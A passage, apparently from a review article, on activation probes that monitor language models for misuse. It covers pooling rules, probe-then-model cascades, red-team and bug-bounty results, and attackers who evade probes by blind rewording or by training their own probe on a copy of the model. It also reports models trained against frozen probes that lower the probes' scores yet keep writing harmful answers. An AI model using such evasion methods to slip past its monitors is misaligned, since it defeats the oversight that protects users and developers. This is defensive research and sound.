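Most of that difference comes from pooling. The moving-average probe is trained the same way as the mean-pooled probe and differs only in how it then combines token scores. It misses 1.7% of the long attacks, but it also flags 13.6% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it would be unusable as the only monitor. The direction carries a signal in long inputs, but the pooling rule has to separate that signal from hundreds of thousands of irrelevant scores.

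Another solution is to train on long inputs, which lowered the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 88% to 1.3%. However, training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. Rolling-window attention achieved a similar result when trained only on short prompts, so a developer who can't afford to train on long inputs can get much of the same benefit from a better pooling rule.

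Neither solution was enough for multi-turn attacks, where the selected probe misses 26% and Flash misses about half as many. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, so the probe had few examples of a harmful purpose emerging over several turns. The moving-average probe misses only 5%, but mainly because it flags almost any conversation about security. These comparisons are also rough, because the test set probably contained only 61 harmless multi-turn conversations, as suggested by false positive rates that are all multiples of 1/61.

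Kramár and colleagues found that a probe's design affected its error far more than its random starting point did. Choosing the best starting point lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while replacing the mean-pooled linear probe with one of the best designs lowered the error from 6.4% to below 3% for typical starting points. They couldn't reliably rank the best designs. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs with a language model, to generate and test about 2,500 designs. The two designs they kept both pooled by maximum, much like MultiMax, and the later one performed about as well as the selected probe.

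The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. In an earlier version of the metric, that weight was only 1, and the selected probe's error was 0.88%, lower than Flash's 1.32%. The mean-pooled linear probe's error was 1.63%, even though it missed every long attack. The researchers later raised the weight to 5 because miss rates were extremely high. A probe can thus have a low weighted error and still fail completely on one kind of input, so an operator should check each kind separately.

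### A cascade with two thresholds

A developer doesn't have to choose between a probe and a language model. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe decides the clear cases and a prompted Gemini model decides the rest. With thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, the rule is:

- score at or below τ₁: allow the request
- score between τ₁ and τ₂: ask the language model
- score at or above τ₂: flag the request

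The selected probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as monitoring with a language model. The cost of a cascade therefore depends almost entirely on the share of requests it defers. If it defers a share f, the cost per request is

C = C_probe + f · C_model

A cascade that defers 8% of requests to Flash costs about 8% as much as sending every request to Flash, and it had a lower error than either monitor alone. The paper's appendix lists the share of deferred requests as about 3%, so the exact saving is uncertain. The error bars also overlap widely, and the researchers drew the cost curves by trying many thresholds and looking at the test results, which may make the best point look slightly better than it would in use. Another cascade had a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost, which would require deferring about 2% of requests.

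It may seem odd that adding a weaker monitor can improve a stronger one. To see why, sort the requests by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. Now let the probe allow the k lowest-scoring requests itself. The total error changes by

L(k) = Σ_{i=1}^{k} (loss if the probe allows request i − loss if the model decides)

A term is negative if the model would have flagged a harmless request that the probe correctly allows. The cascade has lower error than the model alone when these corrections outweigh the attacks that the probe wrongly allows. A similar sum covers the highest-scoring requests. Kramár and colleagues find the best thresholds by repeatedly assigning to the probe the requests that add the least error per model call avoided.

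### A probe that runs while the model answers

The Gemini study covers only what users send. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe that also monitors Claude's answers as they appear, so it must decide before the text is complete. This complicates training, because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin identically and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared beginning, even though nothing there is harmful.

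The solution has two parts. During training, the probe averages its scores over the last 16 tokens, which reduces the effect of isolated spikes. Each position t then contributes to the training loss with the weight

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score and τ is set to 1. If the harmless beginning scores −4 and the harmful part scores 4, a position in the harmful part has about 3,000 times the weight of one in the beginning. The probe can therefore keep its score low until harm appears. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes any position with a high score, as it should, because a single high score could interrupt the answer. Both parts improved the probe, and using them together worked best. In deployment, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs to store only one number.

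The probe reads all layers by joining their activations into one long list. Performance fell as the researchers used fewer layers, and using all of them adds little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, they estimate that an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. Their estimate assumes that the model has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) lists 62 layers of 5,376 numbers for the same model, which would raise the probe's figure to about 667,000. The separate classifier would still need about 12,000 times as many operations.

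In the production system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh a moderately high score from the probe. Unlike the Gemini cascade, this system has only one threshold for deferral, and the probe can't block an exchange without running the classifier. The probe can still let an exchange through on its own.

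Cunningham and colleagues compared the system with three earlier designs. The first examined inputs and outputs separately, and the second used one large classifier for the whole exchange. The third was a cascade of two separate language models.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
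| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Most of the last reduction in compute comes from replacing the first language model with a probe. The first model used about a third as much compute per input as the second and checked all traffic, while the second checked about 10%. If running the second model on all traffic counts as 1 unit of compute, the total was 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43. The probe used negligible compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, so the total fell to about 0.055. This is about an eighth of the earlier total, in line with the reported reduction.

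Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its cascade with a probe adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic and has a refusal rate 87% lower than the original system's. The 87% is relative to the 0.38% refusal rate reported in an earlier paper. The reduction is only about a third relative to the 0.073% that the table gives for Anthropic's own implementation of the older design. The cascade with a probe also refuses slightly more than the cascade of two language models, so its main advantage is that it uses less compute.

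A developer could also reuse more of the model than a probe does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large Claude model as a classifier. It performed about as well as a separate model with a quarter of the large model's running cost. Their moving-average probe performed between separate models with 2% and 9% of that cost. As the first stage of a cascade, either method cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. The costs they give for the retrained layer and the probe are illustrative because the true ones are confidential.

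### High-stakes conversations

The best pooling rule depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. Many of these conversations are legitimate, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on examples generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and chat conversations.

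Mean pooling was among the three best rules tested, close behind attention, while reading only the last token consistently performed poorly. This contrasts with the Gemini results, but the inputs here were at most about 4,000 tokens long. Also, whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while a cyberattack request may occupy a few lines of a large codebase. Mean pooling is reasonable for evidence spread throughout the text, but it fails when only a tiny part of the text contains the evidence.

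The probes achieved an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to that of separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. An attention probe on this model needs about 16,000 operations per token, a millionth of the 16 billion that an 8-billion-parameter model needs. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could be used alone if a false alarm directly affected users.

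These tests were easier than ordinary traffic in some ways. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned its idea of high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with it. The researchers also removed ambiguous examples and made half of each test set high-stakes. The probes still made simple mistakes. One flagged a question about taking a food delivery through emergency exit doors until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

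Adding 32 labeled examples from the intended setting improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers did not give their fine-tuned language models the same extra data, so it isn't clear that probes benefit more from it than those models do.

McKenzie and colleagues also built a cascade, which sends the requests whose probe scores are closest to the median to a second monitor and averages the two monitors' scores. Sending 40% of requests to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model worked as well as running that model on every request. The median is a sensible place to look for uncertain cases only because half of the test examples were high-stakes. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, the median request would be an ordinary harmless one, and the cascade would run the larger model on requests that don't need a second check.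 Thresholds on the probe's score, as in the Gemini and Claude systems, avoid this problem.

### Spending more computation to get a better signal

Extra computation can also make a probe's input easier to classify. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared two ways of doing this on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested both on detecting harassment and violence, detecting incorrect answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

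In prompted probing, the monitor gives the model the passage again, followed by a question such as whether it contains violence. A linear probe then reads the last activation before the answer. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token. This was generally the most effective method when the researchers had few labeled examples. It also usually worked well when the test data differed from the training data, such as when the probe was trained on English and tested on other languages.

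The main drawback is that the model has to read the passage a second time. Putting the question only at the end limits the extra computation when there are many categories to check, because the model can process the passage once for all of them. A 1,000-token passage and ten 50-token questions then take 1,500 tokens in total. If the category also appeared before the passage, the model would have to read the passage again for each category, processing more than 10,000 tokens. Naming the category in both places was only slightly more accurate than naming it only at the end.

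The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, which does most of its extra computation before deployment. OpenAI's version had about 512,000 features and trained on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text, followed by 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. For each feature, the monitor takes the highest value across the passage, and a linear classifier combines the 1,000 features that best separate the two classes. With plenty of labeled data, the monitor performed about as well as prompted probing and better than an ordinary probe on the last token, but it performed poorly when the text changed from English to other languages.

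Taking the maximum helped with the autoencoder's features but not with raw activations. This is probably because a feature tends to have one meaning, so its highest value shows that something relevant appeared in the passage. A coordinate of a raw activation mixes many features, so its maximum may come from an unrelated one.

With enough training data, all three kinds of probe could outperform asking GPT-4o directly, most clearly for incorrect factual answers. Tillman and Mossing note that they put little effort into their prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence. Probes may therefore be most useful when a developer needs a new detector quickly or can't afford a separate model for each task.

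### Which deployed models use probes

Google and Anthropic both say they use probes in products. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and that these probes target cyberattacks. They don't name the versions. Cunningham and colleagues write that the cascade with a probe guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it.

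Both papers date from January 2026, and newer models may use different monitors. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic describing the classifiers on Fable 5, a later model, as "separate AI systems". That phrase doesn't fit a probe on Claude's own activations well, but it does fit the second stage of a cascade, so we can't tell from it whether a probe screens Fable 5's traffic.

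The OpenAI study is a research comparison and reports no deployment. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a cascade whose first stage is a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology. This cascade divides the labor in the same way, but its first stage may not read GPT-5's activations.

### How much a few directions explain

These monitors all use a small part of the information in a model's activations. A linear probe on one layer uses a single direction. The selected Gemini probe is more flexible, but its first layer has a width of 100, so its score depends on at most 100 projections of each activation. Tillman and Mossing found that ten autoencoder features, each with its own direction, were nearly enough to detect harassment when they had plenty of labeled data.

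The Gemini results probably understate how accurate a single-direction probe can be. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on 12 public classification datasets covering subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, but a logistic regression from earlier work, which is also a linear probe, reached 0.944. Their best designs reached 0.975. They attribute their linear probe's poor result to training settings tuned for larger probes. The same settings may have weakened the linear probes that detect cyberattacks, in addition to the harm from mean pooling.

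An accurate monitor needs more than a compact signal at each token. A developer could find a single direction that identifies harmful requests very well and still build a poor monitor by averaging over too many tokens, using only one layer, or training on too few kinds of conversation.

A small probe's accuracy is also weak evidence that safety training concentrated safety behavior in a few directions. On the public datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that simple probes worked well even with the base version of Gemma 2 9B, which had received no safety training. Those datasets don't test for harmful requests, but *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that linear probes could identify harmful prompts in base models too. If pre-training already makes harmful prompts easy for a probe to detect, a developer might be able to spread refusal over more directions without making the probe much less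 accurate. These monitoring studies didn't test this, because none compared the same probe on models with more and less concentrated refusal.

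## Monitors under adversarial pressure from users

The error rates so far come mostly from requests not written to fool a monitor. A user who wants a harmful answer can disguise the request, see whether it gets through, and try again. Kramár and colleagues tested the Gemini monitors on two sets of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks.

### Known jailbreaks and automated red teaming

For the first set, the researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks to their short attack prompts. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attack prompts to disguise them, and an automatic grader checked that the resulting answers were still harmful. The last column shows false alarms on short, harmless questions about security, because a monitor can catch more attacks just by flagging more requests.

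| Monitor | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-teaming prompts missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Linear, moving average | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected probe) | 2.4% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Rolling-window attention, pooled by maximum | 3.6% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| Later AlphaEvolve design | 11.3% | 27.6% | 5.4% |
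| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.7% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.6% | 33.9% | 6.7% |

The two linear probes use the same direction and differ only in pooling and threshold. Both flag about 1% of short ordinary prompts, but the probe that averages over the whole text misses 70% of the known jailbreaks, while the one that uses a moving average misses 3%. Most of these jailbreaks therefore left a clear signal along that direction, which averaging over the whole text diluted. The moving-average probe also raises many false alarms on long inputs. The selected probe catches about as many known jailbreaks with far fewer false alarms.

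The selected probe misses twice as many red-teaming prompts as Flash. Part of this gap comes from how readily each monitor raises an alarm. With a different pooling rule, the same type of probe comes close to Flash in both misses and false alarms on security questions. The probe's design also matters, since the AlphaEvolve probe misses fewer red-teaming prompts than the selected probe and flags fewer harmless questions.

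Kramár and colleagues call the second set "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each prompt in one attempt, without revising it after seeing a monitor's decision. An attacker working against one particular probe would probably succeed more often. The researchers write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and cite work arguing that doing so is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

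Even a monitor with a miss rate of 2.4% offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of escaping the monitor, 100 attempts would give a 91% chance of at least one success. But the attacker would set off about 40 alarms on average before the first success. An operator who counts alarms per account could notice this, and Kramár and colleagues see their probes as a supplement to user-level measures.

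### Red teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's cascade, which includes a probe, against people who had time to adapt. They offered bounties to red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

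The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no strategy that met the standard on all eight questions. The system's 0.05% refusal rate on production traffic is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals, since some refusals may have been correct.

Red-teamers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the cascade that uses a probe as its first stage. That is the lowest rate among the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, but the counts are too small to rank the systems. The cascade of two language models had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. The oldest design had 13 in 695,000 attempts, and even at that rate the chance of one or none would be 12%.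 There is no sign that replacing the first language model with a probe weakened the cascade, but the results can't rule out a moderate change in either direction.

A bounty program can also miss attacks that more skilled people would find. No participant in the program got the cascade of two language models to answer all eight questions in full detail with a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a domain. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

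Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, with each monitor set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller of two fine-tuned language models and almost as few as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger language model worked better than using either alone or combining the two language models. This is probably because the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with the larger model's scores than the two language models' scores were with each other.

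A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, had already reported that probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors, and that activation monitors withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access. The Gemini results are more mixed, with the selected probe doing better than Flash on known jailbreaks but worse on automated red teaming.

Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 has also held up well in red teaming, although it is unclear whether its safeguards include a probe. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty found two jailbreaks for specific tasks but no universal jailbreak, after about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

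### Failures on unfamiliar text

A monitor can miss an attack that wasn't designed to evade it because the text differs from the monitor's training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this with linear probes and 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. Researchers usually train and test on different prompts from the same datasets. Fomin instead trained on all but one dataset, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

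For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose about twentyfold. Across four models, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can learn to label prompts correctly by recognizing a dataset's style rather than detecting an attack. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the activations with 89% accuracy. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none eliminated the drop in AUROC.

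The probe still did better on disguised requests. At similar false positive rates, it caught 60% of jailbreaks from unfamiliar datasets, while Llama Guard caught 29%. Llama Guard did far better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% to the probe's 65%. Fomin points out that the test measures performance on unfamiliar data, not resistance to adaptive attackers, who would probably evade the probe more often.

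Even a typo that leaves a request's meaning largely intact can disturb a probe that reads a single token. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo sharply rotates the activation at the affected token, but the effect fades quickly over the following tokens. Reading the activation at a later position closed 95% of the resulting gap, leaving 0.6 percentage points, while training the probe on altered text left a gap of 3.7 points.

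### How much a text-only user can control

A user who controls only the text can't set the model's activations directly. To evade the monitor, they have to find text that produces activations with a low score and also gets the model to give a useful answer. If the monitor also scores the response, the score has to stay low until the answer is complete.

These demands conflict, because a disguise that hides a request from the monitor can also make the request harder for the model to answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with four answer options, using two attacks of a kind that had evaded Anthropic's older classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Guessing gives 25%, so the first attack left about 15% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second left about half. The researchers worry about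 this variation because attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

On Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, the rating also depends on how useful the output is. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating, however cleverly it evades the safeguards. Otherwise, the rating depends on how far beyond those tools it takes the attacker, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

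The argument against relying on limited access is that an attacker has to lower only one number to evade a linear probe. Suppose a harmful request scores 8, the threshold is 4, and each rewording moves the activation a distance of 100 in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space. The change in the score then has a standard deviation of 100/√4096, or about 1.6, so about one rewording in 190 lowers the score by at least 4. Someone who can see the score would need far fewer attempts, because they could tell which changes help even when the reduction is small.

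Attacks optimized against activation-based defenses have defeated them, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* notes. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read the start of a model's response. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two adaptive types, but only 65% of attacks selected for low probe scores from just 21 candidates. On a Mistral model, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks. In another Llama test, it stopped every attack but also every harmless request, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell the two apart.

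### Attackers who build their own probe

Users of a hosted model normally can't see the monitor's score, but they may be able to evade the monitor without it. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who know how the monitor works and have a copy of the underlying model, but can't query the monitor. Such attackers can train their own probe and look for harmful prompts that evade it. The monitor can't detect this search because it runs on the attackers' own computers.

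In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with a 1% false positive rate, the deployed probe missed 75% of harmful responses from an attack not designed to evade monitors, and 93% from a version tuned to evade the attacker's own probe. The researchers explain that any retrained probe rediscovers the same direction. Concentration makes that direction easy for attackers as well as developers to find, which is a disadvantage even when nobody can edit the deployed model.

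Attacks are harder when the developer keeps the model's weights private, because attackers can't compute the model's activations. They would have to practice on another model, whose directions may differ, although some of the resulting prompts might still work on the target. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that this uncertainty may already protect some deployments.

Their own defense concentrates the signal even more, but in random directions set by a secret key, one at each chosen layer. Fine-tuning pushes activations toward these directions when the model writes something harmful and away from them when it writes something harmless. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between the response's activations and the secret directions. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so an attacker who practices against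 the wrong key should learn little about the right one.

With this defense, attacks tuned to a different key evaded the monitor 37% of the time. Tuning attacks against four keys at once didn't help them evade a fifth, but this result is uncertain because only 16 prompts got past all four. Fine-tuning lowered scores on capability tests by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The improvement is smaller than the drop from 93% to 37% suggests. The attack designed without regard to monitors evaded the secret-key monitor 68% of the time, and an attacker who knows about the defense could use that attack, so it seems fairer to compare 93% with 68%. Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the deployed monitor. Anyone with the fine-tuned weights could presumably find the secret directions by comparing activations on harmful and harmless responses, so the developer has to protect the weights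 as well as the key.

### What cascades, several probes and refitting add

In a cascade, the second monitor checks only the requests that the probe escalates, so an attacker who lowers the probe's score far enough evades both.

But a cascade also makes the probe harder to defeat, because the operator can set its threshold lower. If scores on ordinary traffic follow a normal distribution, a probe that may flag only 0.1% of requests needs a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. A probe that can escalate 5.5% of requests, as in the Claude system, needs one only 1.6 above the mean. The attacker then has to lower the score by another 1.5 standard deviations. The second stage can also fail. Flash, for example, missed 21% of the red-teaming prompts.

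Using several probes helps most against attackers who can't see the scores. Suppose the example with random rewordings had a second probe on a perpendicular direction, where the request also scores 8. If the monitor flags a request when either score exceeds 4, only about one rewording in 36,500 evades both probes. The second probe hinders an attacker who can see both scores much less, because the activation has to move 4 units along each direction, a total distance of 4√2, or about 5.7, instead of 4. Using 16 such probes increases the distance to only 16.

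The calculation for blind rewording is optimistic because it assumes that the scores change independently. A well-disguised request may lower all of them together, as the code attacks in the study by Chua and colleagues suppressed both the harmfulness and refusal signals. Each extra probe also adds false alarms. Combining a probe with a text classifier may work better than combining two probes, given the evidence that a probe's errors are less correlated with a classifier's than with another probe's.

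Refitting a probe on its old data would do little, since Aremu and colleagues found that retraining leads back to the same direction. The operator has to add examples of the new attack. Anthropic did something similar when it retrained a classifier for Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the retrained classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. That rate applies only to the reported technique and may not hold for the next one.

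Anthropic also prepares for unknown attacks by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary should unlock only low-risk help. In the rewording example, lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 raises the average number of blind attempts needed from about 190 to about 1,450. If harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lower threshold also raises the false positive rate about fortyfold, from 0.003% to 0.13%.

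A linear probe is easier to refit than a language model, but the operator has to learn about the attack first. An attacker who practices on a private copy may give no warning before the attack succeeds on the deployed system.

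## Experiments that train a model against its monitor

Training a model against a probe puts far more pressure on the probe than any user can, because training changes the weights that produce the activations and can follow the probe's gradient to lower the score fastest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, used this pressure to teach models safe behavior that they lacked. The researchers then tested whether direction removal would undo the new behavior and whether a new probe could still detect harmfulness.

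### The probe's score as a training signal

The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B model whose refusal direction they had removed, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developers never trained it to refuse. They fitted probes to activations from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model wrote its own answers to harmful and harmless prompts, and the probes scored every token. Training then adjusted the model to reduce the loss

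L = (1/n) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β · KL

Here n is the number of tokens, and z_k(h_t) is the score that probe k gives the activation at token t. A positive score means "harmful". A token that scores 2 adds 3 to the sum, one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The 1 in the formula is a safety margin, so training stops lowering a token's score once it reaches −1. The KL term measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight. Without this term, a model could get low probe scores by answering everything with nonsense.

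The simplest detector was one linear probe. The most elaborate had 16 probes that read transformed features instead of the activation h itself:

φ(h) = ReLU(Eh + e)

E is a learned matrix, e is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This detector flags a token if any of its 16 scores is positive, so training has to push all 16 below the margin.

Some runs used frozen probes. In others, the researchers refitted the probes after every training step, using the changed model's activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers.

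### Why frozen probes fail

Training against frozen probes reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models remained harmful, averaging above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which automatically grades harmfulness from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell much further when the probes were continuously updated, and scores on general capability tests stayed close to their original level.

Training against a frozen probe can bring the probe loss to zero without improving the model's behavior. Suppose tokens in harmful answers score 3 and tokens in harmless answers score −3, so that each harmful token adds 4 to the loss and each harmless one adds nothing. If training shifts every activation by 4 units against the probe's direction, the scores become −1 and −7 and the loss is zero. The model can still write the same harmful answers, and the two groups' scores still differ by 6.

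Refitting the probe removes this escape. The new boundary lies between −1 and −7, so harmful tokens score 3 again and the loss returns to 4. The model can lower the loss by writing answers whose activations resemble those of harmless text. It could also represent harmful and harmless text alike, which would leave no difference for any probe to detect.

As in the example, activations for harmful and harmless answers in the frozen runs moved together across the fixed boundary and remained separable. In the updated runs, the linear probe rotated by up to about 90° from its starting direction. A probe fitted before training could therefore be useless afterwards, even if a new one worked well.

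The rotation may also explain why the number of probes made little difference. On Mistral, detectors with 1 to 64 non-linear probes produced similar trade-offs between safety and capability, and the single linear probe was comparable. One probe reads only one direction at a time, but if that direction keeps changing, the probe can put pressure on many directions over the course of training. However, the 16-probe detector produced safer models at the checkpoints the researchers selected for further tests.

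The same method made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. In MASK, an honesty benchmark, a model states what it believes when asked neutrally and then faces pressure to contradict it. Asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a secret hearing, while a trained version objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes, and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to pick the most honest checkpoint. One hundred prompts are also too few to rank the three detectors reliably.

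### Direction removal and newly fitted probes

The table compares harmfulness before and after direction removal on 40 prompts held out from training. The last column gives the AUROC of a new linear probe, fitted after training, for separating harmful from harmless answers. This AUROC was 0.88 for the original Mistral model and 0.89 for the original Llama model.

| Model | Trained against | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after direction removal | AUROC of a new linear probe |
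|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 frozen non-linear probes | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | Updated linear probe | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | Frozen linear probe | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 frozen non-linear probes | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | Updated linear probe | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
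| Llama 3 8B | 16 updated non-linear probes | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Standard Llama 3 8B Instruct | (ordinary safety training) | 0.09 | 0.76 | – |

Direction removal raised the standard Llama model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. In the models trained against updated probes, it changed the score by only −0.03 to +0.07. Those changes are too small to interpret individually, since the paper's two sets of scores for the same checkpoints and prompts differ by up to 0.16. The difference between these changes and the increase in standard Llama is far larger than that discrepancy.

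The models trained against probes may not have escaped the trade-off, even though they resist deletion and a small probe can still read them. They may resist deletion only because they almost never refuse. The removal tool judges its edits by how many refusals remain, so it has very little to remove from such a model, however few directions the model's safety depends on. The researchers did not measure how many directions carry the new behavior, so the result doesn't show that the training spread it out.

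Resistance to direction removal also varied with how the researchers refitted the probes. In further runs, they trained a new probe from scratch after every step. Removing the direction then raised harmfulness by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four models. Those models were still much safer than standard Llama, but they had lost a substantial part of the safety they gained in training.

The AUROC results are encouraging for monitoring. New probes reached 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. On three other sets of harmful and harmless text, they reached 0.91 to 1.00. The model evidently did not lower its loss by making harmful and harmless text look alike. New probes worked equally well on models trained against frozen probes, so a model that has evaded one probe can still be monitored with another.

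Still, these tests used answers from existing datasets or from the original models. They show that a trained model still represents the harmfulness of text it is given. A runtime monitor has to recognize the harmful answers that the trained model still writes. Those answers got past the probes during training, so they may well be harder to detect. A new dishonesty probe also did much worse on MASK than on data like its training set. Its AUROC on MASK was 0.69 to 0.72, though the original model's was only 0.73.

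Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found similar results on a smaller scale. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on toxic comments and added a frozen probe's toxicity score to the loss. New probes fitted afterwards had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97, about the same as after fine-tuning without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic text together, which agrees with the shift that the Zurich and Tübingen researchers later measured. But the penalty barely changed behavior. The model gave toxic answers to 35 of 100 test prompts with the penalty and 38 without it. Each condition had only one training run.

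### What the models do instead of refusing

The probe loss penalizes activations that look harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer is. At the selected checkpoints for updated probes, at most 1% of responses to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. Some responses redirected the request toward something harmless. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, the trained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. Many responses, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text such as endless repetition.

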